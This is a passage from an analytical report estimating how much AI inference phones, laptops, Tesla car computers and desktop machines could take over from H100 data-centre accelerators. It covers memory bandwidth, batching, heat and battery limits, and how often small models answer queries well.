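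Jarich says only that "very few" phones have such chips. The 140 million or so devices with Gemini Nano amount to about 3% of the 4.5 billion smartphones that Jarich rounded up to 5 billion. That excludes iPhones and any capable phone without Google's model, but a billion capable phones is still a generous round number. At 45 TOPS each, they would equal 23 million H100s on paper, slightly more than the world's stock at the end of 2025.

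### Why writing speed depends on memory

Having to read the active parameters from memory again for every token puts a ceiling on a processor's writing speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active parameters

On a Xiaomi 15, a 2024 phone with the Snapdragon 8 Elite, Cai and colleagues found that the main processor and the graphics processor could each read memory at up to about 60 GB/s. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB at 4 bits, and the phone has to read all of it for each token, so it can generate at most about 40 tokens a second. The highest speed they measured with a model of this size, Llama 3.2-3B, was 27 tokens a second. That takes only about 0.16 trillion operations a second, or 1% of what the NPU can do, so an NPU with twice the TOPS would hardly increase the speed.

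An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 GB/s, 56 times as fast as the phone. If it served one user at a time, 56 phones would match it, much as the TPP figures suggest. But data centres batch requests, so one reading of the parameters serves many users. With a batch of 32, the H100 can write up to 71,000 tokens a second with the same model, which about 1,800 phones would match. Model size doesn't change this ratio, because a larger model slows both machines by the same factor. A batch of 32 is fairly modest, since the H100 can do enough 8-bit arithmetic for about 150 users in the time it takes to read the parameters once.

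A phone rarely has 32 requests to process at once, because it has one user. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* that single requests also waste the NPU's capacity because its matrix unit often has to wait while a slower unit finishes the previous step. A cloud server can fill these gaps with other people's requests.

Speculative decoding gives a phone some of the benefit of batching. The software guesses the next several tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. A system built by Chen, Xu and colleagues takes its guesses from the documents in the prompt, which works when the answer repeats the documents' wording. On three phones, it finished tasks such as summarising and answering questions 1.06 to 3.81 times as fast. Data centres can also use speculative decoding, but they gain less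 from it when their batches are already large.

### A billion phones in H100s

Phones also sit idle between their owners' requests, while a data centre can keep an H100 busy all day. The last row of this table assumes that each phone generates text for 5% of the day.

| Basis of comparison | Phones to match one H100 | H100s matched by a billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| Rated arithmetic speed (45 TOPS) | 44 | 23 million |
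| Measured arithmetic speed (16 TOPS) | 123 | 8 million |
| Writing speed, one user per H100 | 56 | 18 million |
| Writing speed, 32 users per H100 | 1,800 | 560,000 |
| The same, with phones writing 5% of the day | 36,000 | 28,000 |

The last figure is about 0.14% of the world's stock of accelerators at the end of 2025.

Batching makes the biggest difference. Without it, the phones would match 900,000 H100s instead of 28,000. The number of phones also matters. The 140 million devices with Gemini Nano would match 3,900 H100s, and all 4.5 billion smartphones would match 126,000 if every one had a flagship's memory. The TOPS rating has no effect on the last three rows.

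The 5% is a guess, and a high one for ordinary chat. It means each phone generates text for 72 minutes a day, or about 170,000 tokens. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people read about 4.8 tokens a second, so the owner would need about ten hours to read a day's output. If each owner asked for ten 500-token answers a day, a billion phones would match only about 800 H100s. Agents could raise the share, since they generate a lot of text that nobody reads.

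Phones compare better with an H100 when documents are long. The users in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has a separate key-value cache, and the H100 has to read all 32 caches for every token. The H100 also has a smaller advantage in reading prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed and gains little from batching. The summary in the earlier example has 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. According to Yang and colleagues, the cache takes 12 KiB per token for a small model called Qwen3.5-2B and 160 KiB for another, NEO1.5-2B. If every processor ran at its maximum speed, one H100 would match about 360 phones with the first model and 110 with the second. A billion phones doing this for 5% of the day would then match about 140,000 to 450,000 H100s, or 1–2% of the world's stock. But each phone would have to write about 90 to 220 such summaries a day.

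These figures all assume the data centre would have run the same small model. If it had run a model with 22 billion active parameters, as Dunnmon and colleagues assume, each answer moved to a phone would free about seven times as much accelerator time, though most of that saving would again come from using a smaller model.

### How fast phones read and write

Cai and colleagues provide the most thorough measurements. They ran five models on four high-end Android phones, using five software packages and all three kinds of processor. They cooled the phones before each test, turned off the screens and had each model read or write 256 tokens, so these are best-case speeds. The table shows the fastest results on a OnePlus 15, a 2025 phone, in tokens per second.

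| Model | Reading, NPU | Reading, best other processor | Writing, NPU | Writing, best other processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2,322 | 987 | 63 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,464 | 755 | 34 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 886 | 358 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,411 | 172 | 17 | 14 |

The NPU processed prompts two to eight times as fast as any other processor in the phone, but it generated text more slowly for three of the four models. If the speeds for the 3-billion-parameter model stayed the same over a longer text, the phone would need about 9 seconds to process the 8,000-token document and 33 seconds to write the summary.

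Cai and colleagues trace the slow writing to several causes:

- The NPU's direct path to memory manages only about 40 GB/s, against 60 GB/s for the other processors.
- Producing one token takes about 533 separate operations. Many of them need 1–3 microseconds of useful work, but each round trip between the main processor and the NPU takes 20–30.
- NPU programs have a fixed size. Developers usually allow for a long conversation, and the NPU does the extra work even when the conversation is short. Going from room for 16 tokens to room for 4,096 cut writing speed by 20–24%.

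Reading speed depends heavily on software. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same phone, Qualcomm's own package read 1,464 tokens a second on the NPU, while the popular open-source program llama.cpp read 115 because it left the matrix unit idle. Better software could therefore recover some of the wasted capacity, though mostly in reading, which phones already do well.

Some of the fastest NPU results, including those for Qwen2.5-7B, also depend on rounding the model's intermediate values to 16-bit whole numbers. When Cai and colleagues ran models this way, the models scored 10–42% worse on a standard measure of how well they predict text.

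NPUs sometimes generate text faster than a phone's main processor. On a OnePlus 13T, Yang and colleagues got 24 tokens a second from the NPU with Gemma4-E2B and only 10 from the main processor. With a smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, the main processor was faster, at 61 tokens a second to the NPU's 40. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' designs, since Gemma works with larger blocks of numbers, which suit the NPU's matrix unit. The Gemma result matters in practice because Google builds one version of Gemini Nano 4 on the same E2B model.

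### Models that look at images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and turning an image into tokens requires the sort of arithmetic NPUs do best. Murthy, Mishra and colleagues tested this on a Snapdragon 8 Elite in *Phase Matters* (2026). The NPU ran the image-processing parts of four models 20 to 45 times as fast as the main processor. When running a complete model with half a billion parameters, the NPU processed prompts 1.64 times as fast as the main processor and generated text 1.18 times as fast.

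However, the first request took 27 seconds on the NPU, against 4 seconds on the main processor, because the software had to load the model and prepare it for the chip. Later requests took about 2 seconds on the NPU and 3.4 on the main processor. An app that people open only occasionally might be better off without the NPU.

Realistic jobs take far longer. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-2B navigate a phone's Wi-Fi settings using screenshots. The OnePlus 13T took up to 37 seconds for each step and almost two and a half minutes for all five. The phone took two minutes to summarise a video from 512 small frames. The researchers conclude that recent phones have enough memory for models of this size but are too slow and get too hot for such work.

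### Heat and battery

Most phones have no fan, so they slow down to avoid overheating. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the graphics processors of two phones and had it write a long essay 20 times on each, with a one-second pause between essays. The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens a second, dropped below 30 within a few essays and ended at 24. The Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra peaked at 12 and settled at about 10, but only with the screen off and settings chosen to keep it cool. The researchers tested one phone of each type.

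NPUs run cooler than main processors. In the tests by Murthy and colleagues, after 15 minutes of continuous work, the main processor had reached 82°C and slowed down, while the NPU had levelled off at 66°C. NPUs can still get too hot. During the Wi-Fi task, Yang and colleagues recorded 107°C inside the NPU and 69°C at the phone's surface.

Zou and colleagues, a team from Huawei and several universities, treat 42°C at the back of the phone as the limit of comfort. A phone running at full speed can pass that limit within 100 seconds. In one test, a phone already at 37°C reached it after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. When the researchers lowered the speed of the NPU and memory, the phone ran for 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens before reaching the limit. Short answers are therefore easy for a phone, but an agent that works for an hour would have to run well below top speed.

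The battery sets another limit. The 20 essays used 5% of the iPhone's charge, so a full charge would last for about 400 essays, or less than four hours of writing. The 72 minutes a day assumed above would use about a third of a charge. Zou and colleagues also found that polishing a text on the phone drew at least 1.38 times as much power from the phone as sending it to the cloud. Owners who care about battery life therefore have a reason to prefer the cloud, even when data-centre capacity is short.

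Studies disagree about whether NPUs save energy:

| Study | Device and task | NPU | Main processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | OnePlus 15, writing text, Qualcomm's software on the NPU | 0.32 joules per token | 0.10 joules per token |
| Cai and colleagues | OnePlus 15, reading text, Qualcomm's software on the NPU | 0.006 joules per token | 0.015 joules per token |
| Murthy and colleagues | Snapdragon 8 Elite, whole requests with an image | 2.52 times less energy | – |
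| *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) | Raspberry Pi computer with an added NPU, text | 0.43 joules per token | 1.16 joules per token |

The type of work probably explains much of the disagreement. NPUs save energy when processing prompts and images, and a request with an image involves a lot of both. The Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, also has a much weaker main processor than a flagship phone, so its NPU looks better by comparison. Energy use depends on the software too. With a different software package, the OnePlus 15's NPU used 0.09 joules per token to write text, slightly less than the main processor. Cai and colleagues estimate that better settings would halve the energy Qualcomm's software uses but slow writing by 14%.

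### Memory shared with other apps

A phone's memory also has to hold the operating system and whatever apps are open. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB in total, and a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each would take 3.5 GB. Long conversations need more memory. At 16,000 tokens, NEO1.5-2B's key-value cache alone takes 2.5 GiB, according to Yang and colleagues.

Limited memory can also slow a model down. NPUs need one program for reading and another for writing, and phones often have enough memory for only one at a time. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that switching between them took up 29% of the writing stage in tasks with about 1,000 tokens of context. Running other apps has a smaller effect. When Zou and colleagues ran a model alongside everyday apps, it wrote 1–11% more slowly, and a web browser slowed it most.

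Chip makers hope to get around phones' limited memory. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026) describes running models with 30 billion parameters on a phone, with about 3 billion active for each token. Such a model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so the phone would keep much of it in flash storage, as Apple does. Phones could then run a larger model without reading more data for each token, but they would not write faster than they do with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model.

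Qualcomm also says its new NPU has 50% more on-chip memory, which means it uses the phone's main memory less often. But the Snapdragon 8 Elite's NPU has 8 MiB of the equivalent memory, and a 3-billion-parameter model needs 1.5 GB. Even a much larger increase would leave almost all of the parameters in main memory.

### Laptops

Laptops have bigger batteries than phones, and many have fans and faster memory. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite laptop chip has an NPU with about 80 TOPS, according to TWIML. That gives it a TPP of 640, so 25 such laptops would match one H100 on paper. Geek Culture's *Snapdragon X2 Series Chip Delivers AI Performance Gains* puts the series' memory bandwidth at up to 228 GB/s, nearly four times that of the Xiaomi phone. Matching the writing speed of one H100 serving 32 users would take about 470 laptops.

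Qualcomm advertises up to 220 tokens a second for the chip, which must come from a very small model or a shortcut such as speculative decoding. With a memory bandwidth of 228 GB/s, the chip can read only about 1 GB per token at that speed, enough for roughly 2 billion active parameters at 4 bits. Without a shortcut, a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could reach about 150 tokens a second at best.

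Some laptops are slower. Zou and colleagues tested one that generated 8.8 tokens a second on its NPU with a 3-billion-parameter model. They stored the parameters at 16 bits, so the model took up about 6 GB. The speed therefore corresponds to reading roughly 53 GB/s from memory, no better than a good phone. At 4 bits, the laptop might have been three or four times as fast.

A laptop with an Nvidia graphics card is faster than a phone. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4050 and got a steady 132 tokens a second, more than five times the speed of the hot iPhone. The card did not slow down from heat, but it drew 34 watts. The researchers estimate that a typical laptop battery would last two to three hours, so heavy use would mostly happen while the laptop was plugged in.

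Memory speed also reduces the estimate for American PCs. The 70 million PCs in Dunnmon and colleagues' estimate equal 5.3 million H100s in arithmetic speed. If each had the Snapdragon X2's memory speed of 228 GB/s, they would match only about 150,000 H100s in writing short answers, even running non-stop. If they ran for 5% of the day, they would match about 7,400. Some Macs and gaming cards have much faster memory and many office laptops have slower memory, so the true figure could be a few times higher or lower. It would be higher for work on long documents, as it is for phones.

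## Cars, desktop machines and devices joined over a network

Cars and small desktop machines have more room for cooling than phones, can run from the mains for hours, and often have faster memory. They could therefore answer other people's requests as well as their owner's, and process many at once, as a data centre does.

### Car computers

Tesla calls its current driving computer AI4. The company publishes few details about it, so the AI4 figures below come from Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories. Basenor's *Elon Unveils Digital Optimus* also lists a memory bandwidth of about 384 GB/s and a price of $650. The other rows use Nvidia's ratings for its own chips and those of the Chinese company Horizon Robotics for its own.

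| Car computer | Speed at 8 bits (TOPS) | TPP | Number to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4 | 100–150 | 800–1,200 | 13–20 |
| Nvidia Drive AGX Orin | 254 | 2,032 | 8 |
| Horizon Robotics Journey 6P | 560 | 4,480 | 4 |
| Nvidia Drive AGX Thor | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2 |

Nvidia's ratings probably count operations that the chip skips. If so, its speed on dense calculations, where it skips nothing, is half the rated speed. Some carmakers fit two or more chips per car.

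Tesla deliberately uses a slow chip in its cars. According to SemiAnalysis' older analysis, *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, Tesla does not think a car needs huge computing performance to drive itself, and it sells so many cars that the chip's cost matters a great deal. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise used full-sized graphics processors that cost ten times as much, but in far fewer cars.

Jarich estimates that about 5 million Teslas were on the road at the end of 2024. Tesla has built more than 7 million in total, according to Quartr's *Tesla All-Hands summary* (2025). Many of the older cars have a weaker computer than AI4.

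Running driving software in cars doesn't reduce the load on data centres. A car can't wait for a distant server to tell it to brake, so carmakers have always run this software in the car. Tesla's driver-assistance software has 1.7 million paying users, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), but none of them would steer with a data-centre chip if their car had no chip of its own. Self-driving cars probably add to the load, because companies train the driving models in data centres. A car's computer matters to a cap on data-centre chips only when the car is parked and the computer can do other work.

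### Musk's proposal for parked Teslas

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has suggested several times that parked Teslas could run inference for other people. Jarich dates an early version of the idea to an earnings call in 2024. Musk repeated it on a call in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*. He imagined a future fleet of 100 million cars, each with about a kilowatt of computing hardware, or 100 gigawatts in total. The cars would already have the cooling and power equipment that has to be built for data centres.

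At Tesla's shareholder meeting the next month, he added that owners would have to consent and might earn $100 to $200 a month, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk Suggests Paying Tesla Owners to Use Their Vehicles*.

The multiplication is correct, but both inputs are far from today's fleet. Musk's goal was to build about 5 million cars a year by the end of 2028. At that rate, Tesla would need almost 19 more years to reach 100 million, even if nobody scrapped one. Gigawatts also measure the electricity that chips use, not the computing they do, so the next table converts several fleets to H100-equivalents. It assumes that AI5, Tesla's next chip, is 10 to 12 times as fast as AI4.

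| Fleet | Cars | Speed of each (TOPS) | H100-equivalents on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas on the road at the end of 2024, if all had AI4 | 5 million | 100–150 | 250,000–380,000 |
| Musk's future fleet, with AI4 | 100 million | 100–150 | 5–8 million |
| Musk's future fleet, with AI5 | 100 million | 1,000–1,800 | 51–91 million |
| All US cars and light trucks, with AI4 | 300 million | 100–150 | 15–23 million |

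The first row is less than 2% of the world's stock of accelerators at the end of 2025. The third row is several times that stock, so the proposal depends on putting much better chips in cars.

Tesla's cars now look unlikely to get its AI5 chip for some years. Asked in November 2026 when new cars would get AI5, Musk replied that it was going to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that "Cars will remain at AI4" (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). Tesla has no date for upgrading older cars, according to TecStudio's *Tesla mantém carros no AI4 enquanto direciona chip AI5 ao robô Optimus* (2026). Tesla expects to start volume production of AI5 in the second quarter of 2027.

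The estimate for AI5 is uncertain. In 2025, Musk said the chip would roughly match Nvidia's Blackwell at about a third of the power. A Blackwell chip runs at around 4,500 dense TOPS at 8 bits, at least two and a half times the figure in the table. Either Basenor's numbers for AI4 are too low or the comparison holds only for Tesla's own software.

The last row is a more modest version of an idea from Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas. TipRanks reports that Jonas imagined a Blackwell-class chip in every car, with over 300 million light vehicles in the United States and 1.2 billion worldwide. Even with only an AI4 in each, American vehicles would have roughly as much total computing power as the world's accelerators did at the end of 2025. Equipping that many vehicles would take decades of car sales, though under a cap the stock of accelerators would not grow in the meantime.

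### What an AI4 car could do

AI4's memory is about six times as fast as a flagship phone's. A parked car answering 32 people at once with a 3-billion-parameter model could write up to 8,200 tokens a second, and nine cars would match an H100 doing the same. It took 1,800 phones to match an H100 because each phone served only its owner. With larger batches, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and it would take 13 to 20 cars.

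If 5 million AI4 cars were each available for half the day and ran batches of 32, they would match about 290,000 H100s. That is ten times as many as a billion phones would match if each generated text for 5% of the day, mostly because many users would share each car's computer.

The cars could not run large models, however. A reader of Tom's Hardware cites a 2023 teardown that found 16 GB of memory on the AI4 board. That is far less than the 500 GB that Kimi K2.6 needs. At 4 bits per parameter, 16 GB can hold a model of fewer than 32 billion parameters, because some of the memory is needed for conversations.

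Several practical problems stand in the way:

- **Electricity.** A kilowatt for ten hours a night is 300 kilowatt-hours a month. At 17 cents each, roughly what American households pay, that costs the owner about $50. Musk's proposed payment would cover it.
- **Heat and wear.** Tom's Hardware expects owners to worry about heat stress on the computer, and EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) about battery wear. A car that runs only while plugged in would spare its battery, but it would be available for fewer hours.
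- **Connection.** Text requests are small enough for home broadband. A car in an underground garage may have no connection at all, and any car may drive off halfway through an answer.
- **Privacy.** EVXL also raises this. Strangers' documents would pass through a computer in somebody's garage, which many businesses would refuse to accept.

The payment is a problem too. Matching one H100 takes 13 to 20 AI4 cars, which would cost Tesla $1,300 to $2,000 a month at $100 each. *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* (Blanchard and Burke, 2026) puts the price of cloud computing at $6 an hour. At that price, renting an H100 for half of every day costs about $2,200 a month, which is less than Tesla would spend on the cars at $200 each. A cap would make the cars more competitive by raising the price of accelerator time, and cars with AI5 would cost Tesla far less per unit of work.

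### From parked cars to Digital Optimus

In March 2026, Musk announced a more specific plan. Digital Optimus, a joint project of Tesla and his AI company xAI, is an agent that operates a computer by watching the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. He said it worked in all AI4 cars, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*. Teslarati reported that it would roll out around September.

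No public sign of a trial in customers' cars had appeared by early December. On 2 December, a later version of the project called Groktimus played the video game Diablo IV in a live broadcast (henry, 2026, *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*). Tesla's head of AI said it used the same technology as the company's cars and robots. Some viewers suspected that a person had briefly taken over. henry does not say what hardware the system ran on.

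The design resembles hybrid routing. A small, fast network processes the last five seconds of screen video and decides where to click, while a much larger Grok model, xAI's counterpart to ChatGPT, plans the work. AI4 has too little memory for a model that large, so Grok would presumably run on xAI's Nvidia accelerators. A car doing office work would therefore still need a data centre, though it might use less of its computing capacity.

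Musk also said Tesla was putting millions of dedicated Digital Optimus units at its Supercharger stations, which have about 7 gigawatts of available power. This is more practical than using customers' cars because Tesla would own the units and they would stay connected and in place. A million AI4 computers would equal 50,000 to 76,000 H100s on paper and, at $650 each, cost $650 million. The same number of H100s would cost $1.7 to $2.6 billion at their launch price. These units resemble a scattered data centre much more than consumer devices, so whether a cap covered them would depend heavily on its definitions.

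### Desktop machines for running models

Some people now buy a small computer mainly to run AI models at home or at work. These machines have far more memory than a phone or an AI4 car. The processor and graphics chip share that memory, so a large model can use most of it. The DGX Spark figures below come from Blanchard and Burke, analysts at the research firm Futurum, and the rest come from the manufacturers.

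| Machine | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest model that could fit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Mac mini (M4 Pro, 2024) | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | about 100 billion parameters |
| PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | about 200 billion |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 200 billion |

A $4,500 DGX Spark can hold a larger model than an H100, which has only 80 GB of memory, but the Spark is much slower. Nvidia's advertised 1,000 TOPS is for 4-bit numbers and counts operations that the chip skips. The dense figure is about 500, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000, so eight Sparks match one H100 in arithmetic. Matching its memory speed takes twelve. Eight Sparks cost about $36,000, close to the H100's launch price of $34,000.

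Blanchard and Burke report that the Spark processes prompts at 3,600 tokens a second and generates about 59 tokens a second with models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. The generation speed can't apply to every model in that range. The machine reads memory at 273 GB/s, so at 59 tokens a second it can read about 4.6 GB for each token, enough for 9 billion active parameters at 4 bits. A model that used all 70 billion parameters for every token could reach only 8 tokens a second. Desktop machines therefore suit models with many parameters but few active ones. Companies now build many of their openly available models this way.

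Blanchard and Burke say demand for the Mac mini is strong and that it has repeatedly sold out, but Apple does not publish unit sales. They think it is too early for most households to want such a machine, because of the price and because few home devices could use it. They expect the market to start around 2028–2030.

Their forecast assumes that 86 million American homes eventually have a machine like the Spark. Together these would equal about 11 million H100s on paper, more than half the world's stock at the end of 2025. The result depends almost entirely on how much people use them:

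| Use of each machine | H100s matched on paper | Electricity the machines use each year | Data-centre electricity saved, according to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes a day (about 15 requests) | 19,000 | 21.3 TWh | 0.3 TWh |
| 8 hours a day | 3.6 million | 49.2 TWh | 56.2 TWh |

A household with 15 requests a day would use its machine for only a few minutes, and idling at 28 watts uses far more electricity than the requests do. Blanchard and Burke suggest that schools and small businesses could also have machines, or that owners could sell spare capacity, much as households with solar panels sell power, to reach eight hours of use a day. This would be similar to the parked-car scheme, but the machines would have more memory.

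The claimed energy saving is doubtful. The forecast's totals are consistent with assuming that a data centre would use as much electricity for the computing as the home machines do, plus 60% for cooling and other overheads. But batching makes data centres more efficient, and the analysts' own range for the overhead is 10% to 60%. At 10%, the saving falls to about 39 TWh, which is less than the machines consume.

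People would also have to buy the machines, which would cost nearly $390 billion in total. Blanchard and Burke cite a calculation that a software developer can recover the price of a Spark in about a month. The calculation compares the price with the cost of renting an H100 for 750 hours, so the developer would have to use the Spark around the clock to recover it that quickly. At 2.5 minutes a day, it would take 49 years to reach 750 hours. The analysts estimate that a heavy-use household would save $400 to $1,000 a year, which would repay the price in roughly 5 to 11 years.

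Blanchard and Burke expect home machines to run the models that control household robots, so that the robots can carry smaller chips and batteries. Like driving, this would mostly be new AI work rather than work moved out of data centres.

### Splitting one model over several machines

Several machines can share a model that is too large for one. A language model consists of layers, and each token passes through all of them in order. One machine can hold the first layers, another the next, and so on. Each sends its intermediate result to the next machine. Once the last machine has produced a token, the first starts on the following one.

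A LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB of memory at 4 bits, so it would fit in the 48 GB that three parked AI4 cars have between them. For each token, the cars would need a total of about 91 milliseconds to read the parameters. If each message between cars takes 20 milliseconds over the internet, the three messages per token would add another 60 milliseconds. The cars could then produce at most 6 or 7 tokens a second, slightly faster than most people read.

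Real systems have reached similar speeds. Petals, a volunteer project that splits models over computers on the internet, generates up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and up to 4 with Falcon (180 billion), according to its developers. That is tolerable for a chat but slow for an agent or a model that reasons at length. At 6 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost an hour.

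More cars would not speed up the answer, because only one car works on a given token at a time. Engineers can avoid this by splitting every layer, so that all the machines work on the same token at once. But the machines must then exchange results about twice per layer. The LLaMA model has 80 layers, so each token needs about 160 exchanges. At 20 milliseconds each, one token would take more than three seconds. Inside a data-centre rack, an exchange takes microseconds, which is why accelerators can split layers this way.

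Long prompts also produce intermediate results that are slow to send between machines. This model's intermediate result for one token is only about 16 KB, but for an 8,000-token document the total is 131 MB. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need 52 seconds to send that to the next machine. The document's text is only about 32 KB and would take a hundredth of a second.

Chen and colleagues describe further difficulties. Devices differ in speed and memory, so the slowest tends to delay the rest. Wireless links suffer from interference and dropped data, and a moving phone has to switch between masts. Each machine also stores part of the conversation's key-value cache, so if one disconnects, the others have to replace its part before they can continue.

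A fast cable removes most of these problems. Nvidia gives the DGX Spark a high-speed network port and says that two joined machines can run a model with 405 billion parameters. Five would have enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, would cost about $22,500 and could fit on one desk. They could serve an office, but would generate text far more slowly than the 72-chip rack in Epoch AI's example.

Separate requests are much easier to spread across devices. If 10,000 people each ask a short question, 10,000 devices can answer without exchanging anything, and a slow or broken one delays only its own user. Sorting a million documents can be divided the same way, as can trying many answers to one problem and picking the best. Tom's Hardware compares Musk's idea to SETI@home and Folding@home, projects in which volunteers' PCs worked on separate pieces of scientific data. This needs little bandwidth, but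 each device has to hold a complete model. Pooling a million AI4 cars this way would therefore produce many more answers, but it would not allow them to run a model too large for one car.

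## Which tasks small models can handle

A device can run only a model that fits in its memory, so the work that could move from data centres to devices depends on which requests such a model answers well. Dunnmon and colleagues' figure of 88.7% comes from *Intelligence per Watt*, in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on about a million queries.

### What the study measured

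Every query was single-turn, with one question and one answer. Half of the million queries came from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, and half from NaturalReasoning, a set of mostly scientific and technical questions. The researchers added two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They dropped nonsensical queries, non-English chats and anything longer than 32,000 characters.

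The 88.7% is the share of queries that at least one local model answered successfully. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, managed 71.3%.

| Source | Type of query | Best single local model | At least one local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real chat messages | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| NaturalReasoning | Science and technical questions | 64.9% | 63.0% or about 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions on many subjects | 80.4% | 93.4% |
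| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level exam questions | 51.5% | 83.6% |
| Headline figure | All four | 71.3% | 88.7% |

The overall figure of 71.3% matches the simple average of the four scores above it, within rounding, so exam questions count as much as real chats. For someone who only chats, the figure would be closer to 89%.

The NaturalReasoning figures conflict. In the study's breakdown by subject, at least one model solved 63.0% of these questions, which is impossible if the best single model solved 64.9%. Elsewhere the study gives 80.9% for local models in August 2025. If 63.0% is right, the average for all four sources falls from 88.7% to about 85%.

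### Twenty attempts at each question

Counting a query as covered when any of 20 models gets it right is generous, especially for multiple-choice exams. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and if 20 models guessed independently and at random among ten, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models do better than chance and tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it probably explains part of the jump from 51.5% to 83.6% on SuperGPQA.

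The same effect explains why local models beat frontier models on three of the four sources, one of the study's more surprising results. The study compared the best answer from more than 20 local models with the best from only three frontier models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers attribute the local models' lead on reasoning tests to this difference in the number of models.

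A laptop would reach 88.7% in daily use only if it stored all the models and its software could pick, before any of them answered, one that would get the question right. Dunnmon and colleagues' estimate of a 2–4-fold gain applies the 88.7% to PCs that run a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. The figure for one model would have been a better choice, although it comes from the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

### Hard questions and easy ones

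Coverage also varies by field, from 60% for architecture and engineering to more than 93% for creative subjects and the humanities. But GPT-OSS-120B's scores show that a question's difficulty matters more than its field.

| Field | WildChat | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 93.4% | 90.6% | 72.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 90.0% | 73.2% | 51.6% |
| Medicine | 88.9% | 78.8% | 48.0% |
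| Law | 87.1% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 84.8% | 75.5% | 36.2% |

The model did well on chat messages in all five fields and much worse on graduate-level questions, including those about the arts. A router would therefore have to estimate how hard each question is. Sorting by subject, such as keeping legal questions in the data centre and sending artistic ones to the laptop, would not be enough.

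WildChat is also an easy sample in one respect, because almost half of its queries concern the arts, entertainment and media, where many answers are acceptable.

### How the study graded answers

The exams have answer keys. For NaturalReasoning, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it true or false. Chat messages rarely have one right answer, so GPT-4o compared the local model's reply with another model's and picked the better one. It judged replies to factual and technical requests only on correctness, and all other replies also on helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity. A tie counted as a success for the local model.

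According to the paper's methods section, the rival replies came from Qwen3-235B, an open model with 22 billion active parameters, just above the study's limit of 20 billion for a local model. In their summary, the researchers instead name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were frontier models at the time. If the methods section is right, the chat scores show that small models had caught up with a good open model of 2025, which is easier than catching up with a frontier model.

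A tie also means only that GPT-4o rated the two answers equally. It may have missed errors that an expert, or the person who asked, would have noticed. The chat scores therefore probably overstate how often a user would be equally happy with the small model, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### From a desktop computer to a phone

In this study, a "local" model is one with up to 20 billion active parameters. The main test machine was an Apple Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. GPT-OSS-120B qualifies as local because few of its parameters are active, but all 120 billion take up about 60 GB at 4 bits each, too much for the 8 GB of memory in an iPhone 16 Pro.

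The researchers also tested smaller models on an iPhone 16 Pro, using a subset of the queries. All the models in this table had 4-bit parameters.

| Model | Machine | Correct | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 37 seconds |
| Gemma 3 4B | iPhone 16 Pro | 32.0% | 34 seconds |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | iPhone 16 Pro | 28.5% | 29 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | Mac with M4 Max | 44.5% | 3.5 seconds |

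The highest score on the phone was 42.5%, from Qwen3-4B at 16 bits per parameter, but each query took about a minute and a half. The queries differ, so this score can't be compared exactly with the 71.3% or the 88.7%, but the gap is far too wide for the choice of queries to explain all of it. The phone also did worse than the Mac when both ran the same model at 4 bits. The researchers attribute this to a cruder method of quantization and too little memory for the conversation.

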